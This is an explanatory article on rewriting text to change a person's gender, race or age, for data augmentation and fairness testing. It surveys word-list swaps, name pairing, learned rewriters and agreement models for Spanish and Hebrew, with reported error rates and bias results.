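# Rewriting text to change a demographic attribute: trained models, word lists and tests of fidelity

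## What demographic rewriting is for and what a faithful rewrite must keep

Demographic rewriting means changing the gender, race, age or religion of a person or group in a text while leaving everything else unchanged. For example, changing the woman to a man in "The waitress says she loves her new job, and her brother is proud of her" gives "The waiter says he loves his new job, and his brother is proud of him." Five words change: the noun and four pronouns. The brother, his pride and the new job stay the same. The pronouns need some care because *her* becomes *his* in the first two instances and *him* in the last.

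A *demographic axis* is a dimension such as gender, race or age, and an *attribute* is a value on it. In the waitress example, the axis is gender, and the rewrite changes the attribute from "woman" to "man". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) uses three axes: gender (man, woman, and a combined "non-binary or underspecified"), race and ethnicity (six attributes from the US census) and age (five attributes, from child to senior).

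A *coreference chain* is all the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. Here the chain is *waitress*, *she* and the three instances of *her*; the brother is not part of it. *Agreement* is the grammatical rule that one word's form must match another's in gender, number or person. Because of agreement, *waiter* needs *he*, and a rewrite to a non-binary person would also have to change the verb ("they love", not "they loves"). English needs relatively few such changes. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) reports that job profiles in French, Spanish and German needed extensive rewriting, while English profiles often barely changed.

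The two sentences form a *parallel pair*, an original matched with its rewrite. A *reference rewrite* is one that a person wrote and that researchers score a system's output against. A *label* is the answer that a dataset records for a text. In a sentiment dataset, the waitress sentence would have the label "positive", which is still correct for the waiter sentence.

### Two uses

The first use is to balance training data. Text from the web and books mentions some groups far more than others. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men, and note that the training data for PaLM, a large Google language model, had five and a half times as many masculine pronouns as feminine ones. A model trained on such text also learns which groups appear next to which jobs, hobbies and insults.

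In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed *counterfactual data augmentation* as a remedy for gender bias. For every training example with text x and label y, they add a second example with the rewritten text c(x) and the same label. Suppose that 90 sentences about doctors say *he* and 10 say *she*. After augmentation there are 100 of each, and the word *doctor* no longer predicts the pronoun. Their main experiment used models that decide which words refer to the same person. They measured bias as the gap between a model's score for linking an occupation to *he* and its score for linking it to *she*. Augmentation cut the average gap by 66% in one model without lowering its accuracy.

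*FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness methods, offers "two-sided" augmentation, which keeps both the original and its rewrite, and "one-sided" augmentation, which keeps only the rewrite. One-sided augmentation saves training time, but swapping the gender in every sentence turns a 90/10 split between genders into a 10/90 split, so a user who wants balance has to rewrite only part of the data.

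Because augmentation is meant to break associations with a demographic attribute, a rewriter must leave alone words that are statistically linked to one gender but do not name it. Qian and colleagues therefore do not change words like *surgeon* or *pink*. If a rewriter changed both *she* to *he* and *nurse* to *surgeon*, the new sentence would still contain the association between gender and occupation. They concede that the method also weakens every association with an attribute, including harmless ones.

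The second use is testing whether a model's output changes when it gets the rewrite instead of the original. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ran this test on a classifier that scores internet comments for toxicity. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They call a classifier f fair in this sense if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every rewrite x′ of it, where ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate.

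Researchers now run the same test on much larger systems. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audits language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changing a patient's gender and first name while holding the complaint, vital signs, history, medications and allergies constant. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model, which grades a chatbot's answers during training. They kept the answer identical and changed only the person in the question. The reward model gave the higher grade to the version with a man in 73.8% of comparisons, and to the version with a white person in 69.0%.

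### How a model learns to rewrite

The older way to rewrite text is *word-list substitution*, which replaces each listed word with a fixed partner, such as *king* with *queen*, and sometimes also applies grammar rules. The alternative is a *learned rewriter*, a neural model that reads the text and writes a whole new version, using context to determine what to change.

Most learned rewriters are sequence-to-sequence models, a design that became prominent in machine translation with *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014). Such a model reads the source text x and produces the target text y one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the source and the words it has already written, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

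$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training shows the model many parallel pairs and adjusts its parameters to make the correct targets more probable. In the waitress pair, for example, the model is given the full original and the output so far, "The waiter says", and the adjustment raises the probability of *he* as the next word and lowers that of *she*. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns to copy most words and change those that refer to the person in question. The model also needs a chosen word, which identifies the person to change, and a target attribute. Qian and colleagues put both at the front of the input, so their model learns P(rewrite | text, chosen word, target attribute). To produce a rewrite, the trained model can pick the most probable word at each step.

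This procedure does not explicitly address coreference or labels, so the model handles them only as well as the training pairs do. If the people who wrote the pairs missed pronouns that needed changing, the model learns to leave some unchanged too.

### Six requirements

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a rewrite fully changes the intended attribute while keeping the rest of the meaning, the label and fluent grammar. Research groups split it into different criteria. Qian and colleagues told their annotators to change all references to the chosen person, stay close to the original meaning and write fluent, grammatical text. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, asked raters whether the rewrite is fluent and consistent, whether it still refers to the attribute, whether it should have the same label, and how similar its meaning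 is to the original. Combining these criteria with the errors that these and other groups report gives six requirements, and a rewrite can meet any one of them while failing another.

A rewrite must express the new attribute and no longer express the old one, a requirement called *attribute transfer*. The attribute therefore has to change at every mention of the person. One annotator, asked to turn a male student into a woman, wrote "In her second year he neglected his medical studies". The sentence is grammatical and keeps its other content, but only one of the three pronouns changed. Words that appear on no list of identity terms can also imply the attribute. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where replacing only the first word would produce "Jews go to church". This is why Fryer and colleagues have raters look for implicit references as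 well as explicit ones.

A faithful rewrite must leave everyone except the targeted person unchanged. Demir and colleagues use a rule-based swap that turns "His advice to his son was to trust himself" into "Her advice to her daughter was to trust herself". The result is grammatical and changes every mention of the father, but it also turns the son into a daughter. They accept this because the rules are fast. Human writers could make a similar mistake by assuming that couples are heterosexual. Qian and colleagues worried that annotators would turn "she saw her husband" into "he saw his wife" when the instruction called for "he saw his husband", but their experts found no such case in the sample they checked.

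The rewrite must also keep the rest of the meaning. Another annotator replaced "Peralta's mythmaking" with "Their mythmaking", which is grammatical and removes the gender as instructed, but no longer names Peralta. The standard is stricter in medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of clinical recommendations, instructs the rewriting model to swap pronouns, gendered nouns and phrases like "52-year-old male" and to leave all other medical content exactly as written.

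*Label preservation* can fail even when every edit is correct. Qian and colleagues give an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "John saw his aunt" does not entail "John saw his uncle", but changing "aunt" to "uncle" makes the two sentences identical, so the first now entails the second and the old label is wrong. Garg and colleagues describe a social version of the problem, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult on many forums, while "That's so straight" is not. When they ignored this asymmetry and trained a classifier to give both versions of a comment nearly the same score, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught. One author judged that 27 of those 83 had an asymmetric counterpart.

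Chatbot prompts often have no correct label, only better or worse answers, so the question is whether the ideal answer should stay the same when the demographic attribute changes. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), raters decide this before they compare two answers for bias. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts in advance. In 1,737 pairs the answers should match (cooking instructions for a black or a white user), in 379 they should differ (notable female or male filmmakers), and in 466 either is acceptable (advice before a blind date). So for about a third of the pairs, a difference between the two answers would not by itself be evidence of bias.

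Failures of fluency are the easiest to notice. "Unfortunately for him, I recently changed him schedule" has the right attribute throughout and its meaning is clear, but it is ungrammatical. It is harder to notice when a fluent rewrite doesn't properly change the attribute. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model picks the best replacement from a list, with grammar, context, naturalness and semantic fit as separate criteria. The model's instructions include a worked example in which the best way to make "the young researcher" old is "the senior researcher". That phrase reads naturally, but *senior* before a job title usually means rank, and a senior researcher may well be thirty-five, so the replacement arguably achieves fluency at the expense of attribute transfer.

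Lastly, a rewrite should make no needless edits. An annotator changing a film director from a man to a woman replaced the surname Spielberg with Jenkins, although a surname doesn't indicate gender. Another turned "her parents" into "her young adult parents", which matches the target age but is a phrase hardly anyone would write. This requirement doesn't mean making as few edits as possible. Fryer and colleagues argue that edit distance is poorly suited to long or complicated texts, because removing every trace of an attribute can take many changes. For example, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves needs more than one new word.

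Researchers also disagree about whether a first name counts as part of the attribute. Qian and colleagues change names where appropriate, reasoning that names carry associations too. EQUITRIAGE changes the name and gender together in its main comparison, then changes each alone, which yields patients such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Changing them separately seems better for a test, because otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the model's output.

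### Truth about the world

A rewrite can meet all six requirements and still be false. In one passage from Qian and colleagues' data, Queen Victoria complains to Lord Melbourne about living with her mother. The rewrite replaces her with King Victor, who never existed. The annotator changed the accompanying reading question in the same way, so the answer is still correct within the rewritten text. Qian and colleagues argue that research data need not replicate the world and could just as well describe a past in which the first human on the moon was non-binary. But they advise against using the method on misinformation data, where the label depends on who really did what.

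Lu and colleagues, by contrast, left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to someone with a proper name, because they considered it semantically incorrect to swap the gendered word in a phrase like "Queen Elizabeth". This keeps the facts intact but also preserves any gender imbalance among named people.

Some rewrites produce a statement that is impossible, not just false. EQUITRIAGE builds no pairs from 22 cases that involve pregnancy or complaints of the prostate, testicles, ovaries or cervix. If a rewrite gives a man an ovarian complaint, the model has no correct answer to give, so the test has nothing to compare.

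### What errors do to the results

A bad rewrite in training data is one poor example among many, although augmentation copies the original label onto it without any check that the label still fits. In a test, a bad rewrite can directly produce a false finding. In the aunt and uncle example, the correct answer is "does not follow" for the first version and "follows" for the second. A tester who counts changed answers would record gender bias in a model that answered both correctly.

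Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) tried to filter out bad rewrites automatically. Their tool, *HInter*, swaps words from a list, parses both versions, and discards the rewrite if the parts of speech or grammatical relations no longer match, for instance when a possessive *his* in one version corresponds to an object *him* in the other. They report that this reduced false positives by an order of magnitude. They used the parser to decide what counted as a false positive, so the figure covers only errors that show up in the grammar. The rewrite that turned a son into a daughter would pass, because both sentences have the same structure.

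Even when a rewrite is faultless, a change in a model's answer may not be due to the demographic attribute, because models also react to harmless rewording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical exam questions, and that paraphrasing altered 14.1%.

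## Swapping words from a list in English

Several later systems reuse Lu and colleagues' list of 124 hand-picked word pairs, which range from *he–she* and *king–queen* to *monk–nun* and *abbot–abbess*.

The basic version, called "naive", replaces every listed word. The "grammar" version doesn't swap words that refer to someone with a proper name, such as Queen Elizabeth. It also uses part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to decide whether *her* becomes *him* or *his*, so "Her teacher was proud of her" correctly becomes "His teacher was proud of him".

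The grammar version produces better sentences but removes less bias. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and compared the probabilities it gave each occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". Naive swapping cut the average gap by 85%, and the grammar version cut it by 46%. Neither made the model's predictions much worse. The difference is probably due to the veto, which exempts all the named people in Wikipedia, and there are many of them. The measure also somewhat favours naive swapping, because the test pairs were made the same way.

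### Why the veto can backfire

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, argued that the veto could make a bias worse. Their example is a passage about Tom that includes the sentence "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because *he* refers to Tom, the veto leaves the sentence unchanged. Augmentation then adds this copy to the original text, so the training data contains the same sentence about a male executive twice.

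That doubles the raw count. Whether it also raises the *share* of male executives depends on the sentences without names. Suppose 100 sentences about executives are evenly split between *he* and *she*. Of the 50 that name the executive, 40 say *he* and 10 say *she*. Of the 50 that don't, 10 say *he* and 40 say *she*. After augmentation, the named sentences give 80 *he* and 20 *she*, while the unnamed ones give 50 of each. The corpus was balanced, but it now has 130 *he* and 70 *she*, which makes it 65% male. If the unnamed sentences also mostly say *he*, the male share falls, but by less than it would without the veto.

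Hall Maudslay and colleagues made two changes. The first was to stop duplicating the corpus. Duplication makes almost every word occur an even number of times and leaves the vocabulary too small for the length of the text. Their program instead decides once per document, with probability 0.5, whether to swap the gendered words, so the corpus stays the same size. Deciding sentence by sentence could change a person's gender halfway through a story.

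The second change, the Names Intervention, replaces the veto with a list of paired first names. It uses US Social Security Administration records of how many boys and how many girls received each name. Paired names have to match in both how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. If the program matched names only by frequency, it might pair *John* with *Taylor*, which both men and women have, and a man called Taylor would become John. If it matched them only by how strongly they indicate gender, it might pair the very common *James* with the rare *Sybil*. *Sybil* would then appear mostly in contexts where *James* had been, and would become a marker of those contexts.

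The matching works as follows:

1. Take the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender.
2. Give each name two coordinates: the number of people of its main gender who have it, and the number of people of the other gender who do.
3. Compute the straight-line distance between every male name and every female name.
4. Use the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

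For example, suppose male name A has coordinates (1000, 10) and male name B has (900, 300), while female name C has (950, 20) and female name D has (800, 320). Pairing A with C and B with D gives distances of 51 and 102, or 153 in total. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 369 and 284, or 653 in total. The algorithm therefore picks the first pairing, which matches the two strongly gendered names and the two ambiguous ones.

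Some names, such as *Rose*, *Amber* and *Mark*, are also ordinary words, so the program first runs a named-entity recogniser, which labels the names in a text. The program no longer needs to determine who *he* refers to, because the name *Tom* and the pronouns for him all change together.

### Effect on word embeddings

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. They trained embeddings on news text and on Wikipedia, then measured whether words for mathematics or science were closer to male words, and words for the arts closer to female words. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0 means no difference and a positive number means a difference that matches the stereotype.

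| Treatment of the corpus | News, art–maths | News, arts–sciences | Wikipedia, art–maths | Wikipedia, arts–sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| Naive swap, duplicated | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| Swap with veto, duplicated | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| Swap with veto, substituted | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Swap with paired names, duplicated | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
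| Swap with paired names, substituted | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

On news text, the veto again cancels much of the benefit of the naive swap, and pairing names removes most of the bias. The gains on Wikipedia are much smaller. Scores on a third test, which measures how men's and women's first names are associated with career and family words, barely changed on Wikipedia and fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 on news with paired names and substitution.

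The more impressive result is a reduction in indirect bias, such as *football* and *business* being close together because both appear near male words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 most gender-biased words and checked whether they still formed a male cluster and a female cluster after treatment. Using paired names and substitution reduced the purity of those clusters by 58% on news and 39% on Wikipedia. Another method, which subtracts a "gender direction" from the finished embeddings, reduced purity by only 11% and 1% when given the same 5,000 names, so the longer word list alone doesn't explain the improvement.

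The embeddings still held a good deal of gender information. On Wikipedia, a classifier trained on some of the biased words identified which gender the others had originally leaned towards with 88.9% accuracy. But the embeddings stayed useful. Their agreement with human judgements of word similarity hardly changed (0.385 before and 0.380 after on news), and they did better than untreated embeddings on legitimate gender analogies, such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*. The best variant of the rival method got 27.1% of these analogies wrong on news, against 9.3% for untreated embeddings.

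Even the plain 2018 list is still useful. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues, 2024) found that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any single record, increases gender bias, and that swapping the list's 124 pairs counteracts this. The increase was smaller when a larger share of the training data was augmented. The correlation was −0.97 for the balance of male and female words in the model's output, but only −0.28 for sentiment.

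An occasional ungrammatical swapped sentence makes little difference to a word embedding, because the embedding reflects which words occur together across a whole corpus. Errors from word lists matter far more in fairness tests.

### Pronouns, verbs and articles

*Her* can become *him* or *his*, and *his* can become *her* (as in "his coat") or *hers* (as in "the coat is his"). A list with only one replacement per word must therefore get some of them wrong, as in "kiss him friends cheek", which Qian and colleagues quote from the rule-based tool AugLy. Part-of-speech tags fix most of these errors, but they require running a tagger over the whole corpus, and the tagger makes some mistakes too.

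Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, swapped the gendered words in *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Great Gatsby* with rules and a word list, and used a language model only to choose between *him* and *his* or between *her* and *hers*. A rule replaces each *her* with the placeholder "him/his" and each *his* with "her/hers", the model lists its choice for each placeholder, and another rule inserts the answers, so the model cannot alter anything else. This step takes a few hours per novel because queries to the model are rate-limited, while the other rules finish in under five minutes. A final check confirms only that each answer is one of the permitted options, so it would miss *him* in place of *his*. It found no faulty answers in the 7,104 sentences of *Pride and Prejudice* and four in the 3,407 of *Gatsby*.

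Swapping *he* and *she* never affects the verb, but changing either to *they* does, and a plain word list doesn't correct the verb. The language model GPT-3.5 made the same mistake in *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023), where it changed a question beginning "Does she come here" to "Does they come here".

A rule can fix the verb if it knows the subject. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) describes a program that runs a dependency parser, which links each verb to its subject, and makes a verb plural only if its subject was *he* or *she*. "She says the bus comes late" then becomes "They say the bus comes late", with *comes* unchanged. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) uses a parser in the same way and chooses *themself* over *themselves*, partly because readers are more likely to take it as singular.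 *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) adds a language model at the end to correct remaining errors. All of this makes the method slower and dependent on the parser. (Spanish and Hebrew need far more repairs, because adjectives and other words also have to agree.)

The reverse change is harder. A list can't turn *they* into *he*, because *they* often refers to several people. The program would first have to determine how many people each *they* refers to, and verb rules can't do that because it depends on meaning.

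Articles are the easiest case. In the 124 pairs, both words of every singular pair happen to take the same article (*an uncle*, *an aunt*), so a gender swap with this list never needs to change one. Swaps of race or age can require a change, as when "a black man" becomes "an Asian man". Even the trained model of Qian and colleagues once produced "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'", where the human annotator had written *An*. A short rule that checks the next word fixes nearly all of these errors. The rule has to use the word's sound rather than its spelling, because "an Asian man" becomes "a European man", and it has to ignore quotation marks.

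### Words with several senses, and words that are not on the list

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran the Hall Maudslay system on online biographies. It changed the opening of one from "Memory received her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Memory received his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The list pairs *bachelor* with *spinster* and *masters* with *mistresses*, and the program swaps them even when they refer to degrees. Part-of-speech tags don't help, because *bachelor* is a noun in both senses.

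Capital letters sometimes show which sense of a word is meant. Draelos swaps *Count* and *Miss* only when they begin with a capital, so that "I miss you" doesn't become "I mister you". The rule takes almost no computation, but it would still turn a sentence that begins "Count the apples" into "Countess the apples". A more reliable rule would need a model that works out the sense of each word from its context, so the method would no longer be just a list.

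The other option is to leave the ambiguous word off the list. Qian and colleagues note that earlier work left out *black* and *white* because they often name colours. This keeps "a white shirt" unchanged, but the program then can't change "a white man" either. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues, 2022) kept both words in its list for race. Its replacement rule ignores context, so it would turn a white shirt into a black one.

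A related problem arises with words that used to be gendered but no longer are. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to swapping *manager* and *manageress* because it treats every *manager* as a man. A one-way entry in the word list avoids this. Draelos changes *mayoress* to *mayor* but leaves *mayor* alone. One-way entries take little computation, but someone has to judge each word, and the right choice depends on the text. In a novel from 1813, for example, a mayor is probably a man.

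Missing words cause the opposite error. In another biography, the sentence "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself some Python" had *Laura* changed to *Anthony* and *her* to *his*, but *herself* stayed because *himself* and *herself* aren't on the list. Anyone can add them, and Gupta and colleagues added dozens of other words, including *she'll*, *housewife* and *maternity*. Inflected forms need entries too. Draelos's prototype formed plurals by adding an *s*, which produced "mans", so the final version lists every plural and possessive separately and has more than 930 entries.

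It is hard to know when the list is complete. Draelos discovered that *perfume* was missing only when he read the finished *Gatsby* and found a man buying it. Some words also have no counterpart of the other gender. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give *breastfeed* and *uterus* as examples, and Draelos settles for *satyr* as the male version of *nymph*.

A longer list isn't always better. Draelos now swaps *perfume* with *cologne*, *beautiful* with *handsome*, and *petticoat* with *trousers*. This makes sense for a novel set in a world where women and men have exchanged places. In training data, these swaps would preserve the gender associations that augmentation is supposed to break, because a woman wearing perfume would become a man wearing cologne.

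### Names

If a program swaps pronouns but not names, the names and pronouns no longer match. Gupta and colleagues report the output "Onelki Garcia had another interesting outing as she only allowed 1 hit", about a male baseball player. A reader can't tell whether Onelki is a woman or the pronoun is a mistake, and such sentences give a language model trained on them weaker evidence of which names belong to which gender.

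Pairing names fixes this for names on the list. Tokpo and Calders measured how natural the swapped biographies were by computing their perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. The original biographies scored 56.6, and the swapped ones scored 59.8 with paired names and 72.8 without. On internet comments, pairing names gave a worse score, 109.5 compared with 104.6 without it. It isn't clear why, though the many typing errors in the comments may make names harder to find.

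Pairing limits which names the program can swap. The list comes from US records, so it covers foreign names poorly, and it doesn't link nicknames to full names. In the accountancy example, the program changed Memory's pronoun but not her name. Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by replacing every name with a placeholder. Tokpo and Calders point out that real text contains names, so a model trained on placeholders can still be given gendered names when people use it.

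A person can do better, but the work is slow. Draelos found over 50 named characters in *Pride and Prejudice* and over 80 in *Gatsby*, and estimates that mapping the names takes four hours per book. Leaving the names unchanged made the story hard to follow. Swapping the two leads' names also made it hard to follow, because readers already have a picture of Elizabeth and Darcy. Draelos mostly chose names that sound similar, such as *Kit* for Kitty. *Elizabeth* became *Theodore*, partly because the new name needed nicknames to match Eliza, Lizzie and Lizzy.

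### Several people in one passage

Swapping words from a list changes everyone in a text, as when rewriting the father also turned his son into a daughter. This is mostly harmless for augmentation, since the swapped copy still balances the original, but it is a serious fault in a test meant to change only one person.

*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting posts about personal conflicts, with examples that no word list could handle. In one, a man is engaged to Mary, and his daughter resents the money he spends on her. To change only the daughter's gender, the rewriter has to replace *daughter* with *son* and leave the man, Mary and his other children as they are. In the other, the narrator's pregnant wife is exhausted, and his sister tells her to stop complaining. If the narrator becomes a woman and the wife becomes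 a husband, the narrator has to be the pregnant one. "My wife said she was feeling exhausted" then becomes "I said I was feeling exhausted", so several words that have no gender must also change.

A rule could handle the daughter example if the program first found the coreference chains and then swapped words in only one of them. But finding the chains is error-prone. The two coreference models that Lu and colleagues used, which were among the best of their time, scored between 67 and 69 out of 100 on the standard benchmark. A program that relies on such a model will miss some mentions of the right person and change some mentions of the wrong one. The program in *They, Them, Theirs* avoids the problem by keeping only sentences with pronouns of a single gender, which works for collecting training examples but not for rewriting a particular text.

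Correct chains don't guarantee a clear result, either. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* gives "he marveled at her energy" and accepts the rewrite "she marveled at her energy". This changes only one person, as intended, but the woman could now be marvelling at herself, while the original clearly involved two people. Swapping both people would give "she marveled at his energy", which is clear but changes someone who should have stayed the same. A rewrite that is both clear and faithful would need an added name or noun, which a word list can't provide. No such rule can handle the pregnancy example, because it requires knowledge of who can be pregnant.

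### How many sentences come out wrong

Gupta and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 sentences from their gender-swapped data and found errors in 22 of them (4.4%). With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. Most of the errors were mismatches between a name and a pronoun, as with Onelki Garcia.

The figure is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it. Gupta and colleagues looked for grammatical and factual errors, but they don't say how many people checked the sentences, what exactly counted as incorrect, or whether a second person agreed. They built the data from passages of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a random sentence may contain no gendered word for the swap to get wrong. Some errors are also invisible when a sentence is read alone. If the name Garcia is in one sentence and *she* in the next, both look fine. The check also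 didn't cover whether the swap preserved labels, because the data had none, or whether it changed references to people it should have left alone.

The check also didn't cover race, for which the method is much cruder. It replaces first names and surnames independently with random names from another group, so "Vazquez and Maritza" became "Banks and Maritza". Later checks of other word lists found higher error rates.

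Despite an error rate of a few percent, the swapped data still made a model's output more balanced by gender. Gupta and colleagues trained a small language model and had it continue sentences about various professions. They divided the number of continuations about the less frequent gender by the number about the more frequent one, so 1 means perfect balance. Adding the swapped data raised the average from 0.49 to 0.75, with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text. However, it didn't make a classifier built on the model fairer.

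Draelos reports even fewer errors, and a false positive rate of exactly zero, meaning that the program never changes a word without gender. This is true only by definition, because every word on the list counts as gendered, including *Count* at the start of a sentence, where it could be a verb. Draelos corrected missed or awkward words in about 15 sentences of *Pride and Prejudice*, or 0.2%, after reading only excerpts, and in 42 sentences of *Gatsby* after reading the whole book. The paper divides the 42 by the number of gendered words and gets 1%; dividing by the number of sentences gives 1.2%. The sixfold difference between the books may be due more to how much of each one Draelos read than to the novels themselves. Getting the rate that low also took a list refined over six years and about ten hours of naming and proofreading per book.

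## Changing gender in Spanish, Hebrew and Arabic, where other words must agree

The Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "The German engineer is very skilled", and the engineer is a man. A word list that only replaces *ingeniero* with *ingeniera* leaves the article *el* and the adjectives *alemán* and *experto* masculine. They must agree with the noun, so the correct rewrite is "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". In Hebrew, the verb sometimes has to change too.

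Adding *el–la* and *experto–experta* to the list would make the program change every *el* in the sentence to *la*. "El libro" ("the book") would become "la libro", although *libro* is masculine whatever the owner's gender. To avoid this error, the program has to identify which words agree with the engineer.

Agreement also complicates simple tests for stereotypes. If a model has to complete "Ella es ..." ("She is ..."), the grammar alone favours *ingeniera* over *ingeniero*. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of six language models, therefore blanks out both the subject and the occupation and offers two pairs, *él* with *ingeniero* and *ella* with *ingeniera*. This works for short templates, but not for rewriting existing text.

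### Working out which words must change

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a program that rewrites a sentence in four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence. A parser builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Other tools find each word's part of speech, its grammatical tags (such as "masculine singular") and its lemma, or dictionary form.
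2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Infer which other tags have to change.
4. Produce the new form of each changed word from its lemma and new tags. For example, *experto* with the tags "feminine plural" gives *expertas*.

The new part is step 3, which uses a *Markov random field*. This is a model that scores every possible combination of tags by multiplying together smaller scores, one set for each link in the tree:

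$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i(m_i, m_{h(i)})\,\phi_i(m_i)$$

Here n is the number of words, mᵢ stands for the tags of word i, and h(i) is the word that word i depends on. If word i is *alemán*, for example, h(i) is *ingeniero*. The subscript on ψ stands for the two words' parts of speech and the relation between them, such as "adjective modifying a noun". Dividing by Z, the total score of all possible combinations, turns the scores into probabilities.

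The factor ψ measures how well the tags of two linked words fit together. It is high if an adjective and its noun are both feminine, and low if only one of them is. The model learns these values from treebanks, collections of ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, so it needs no parallel pairs. Besides the tags, ψ depends only on the two words' parts of speech and the relation between them, so one set of values covers every adjective that modifies a noun.

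The factor φ discourages needless edits. It equals α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if the tag changes, where α is greater than 1. Zmigrod and colleagues set log α to 1, so α is about 2.7.

Suppose that ψ is 10 when an adjective matches its noun and 1 when it doesn't. Once *ingeniero* has become feminine, leaving *alemán* masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the adjective changes. With a very large α, only the noun would change. Because a tree has no loops, the belief propagation algorithm can find the best combination of tags for the whole sentence without trying them all.

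The same arithmetic shows why the method has trouble with "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("He is an engineer and a writer"). Both nouns refer to one man, but nouns joined by *y* don't normally have to match in gender. If ψ for that link is 1.5 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, *escritor* scores 2.7 unchanged and 1.5 as *escritora*, so it stays masculine and the output is "una ingeniera y escritor". The model would need to include coreference to fix this, but the extra links would create loops, and the calculation would no longer be exact.

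Errors from step 1 can also carry over. *MRL Parsing Without Tears* (2024), which presents a Hebrew parser, warns that the masculine and feminine forms of a Hebrew verb often look identical because writers usually leave out the vowel marks. The parser has to infer the gender from context, and its choice may reflect stereotypes in its training text. The verb's spelling would be right either way, but a wrong gender tag could lead to wrong inferences about the words linked to it.

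### Accuracy in Spanish and Hebrew

To test the program, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences, averaging 37 words. Zmigrod and colleagues compared the program with a few handwritten agreement rules for each language. In the table, *precision* is the percentage of the program's tag changes that were correct, *recall* is the percentage of necessary changes it made, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. *Form accuracy* is the percentage of words with the right final spelling. The scores exclude the noun that the tester changed.

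| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tag accuracy | Form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, handwritten rules | 97.0 | 51.5 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| Spanish, Markov random field | 92.7 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Hebrew, handwritten rules | 89.0 | 40.1 | 55.3 | 86.9 | 83.6 |
| Hebrew, Markov random field | 87.1 | 62.4 | 72.7 | 90.5 | 86.8 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the program performs. Accuracy, precision and recall together imply that only about a fifth of the scored words had to change, so a program that changed nothing would have a tag accuracy of about 80%. Recall is more informative, and it shows that the program missed about one necessary change in four in Spanish and more than one in three in Hebrew. One missed adjective is enough to make a sentence ungrammatical, so the share of completely correct sentences is probably well below 90%.

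### Effect on stereotypes and grammar

Zmigrod and colleagues then used the program to augment training data in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. For each language, they took a million Wikipedia sentences, added rewrites of those that mention a person, and trained a language model on the result. They measured stereotyping as the gap between the log-probabilities of phrases like "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" ("The good engineer"). They measured grammaticality as the gap between a correct phrase and an incorrect one, such as "El ingeniera bueno".

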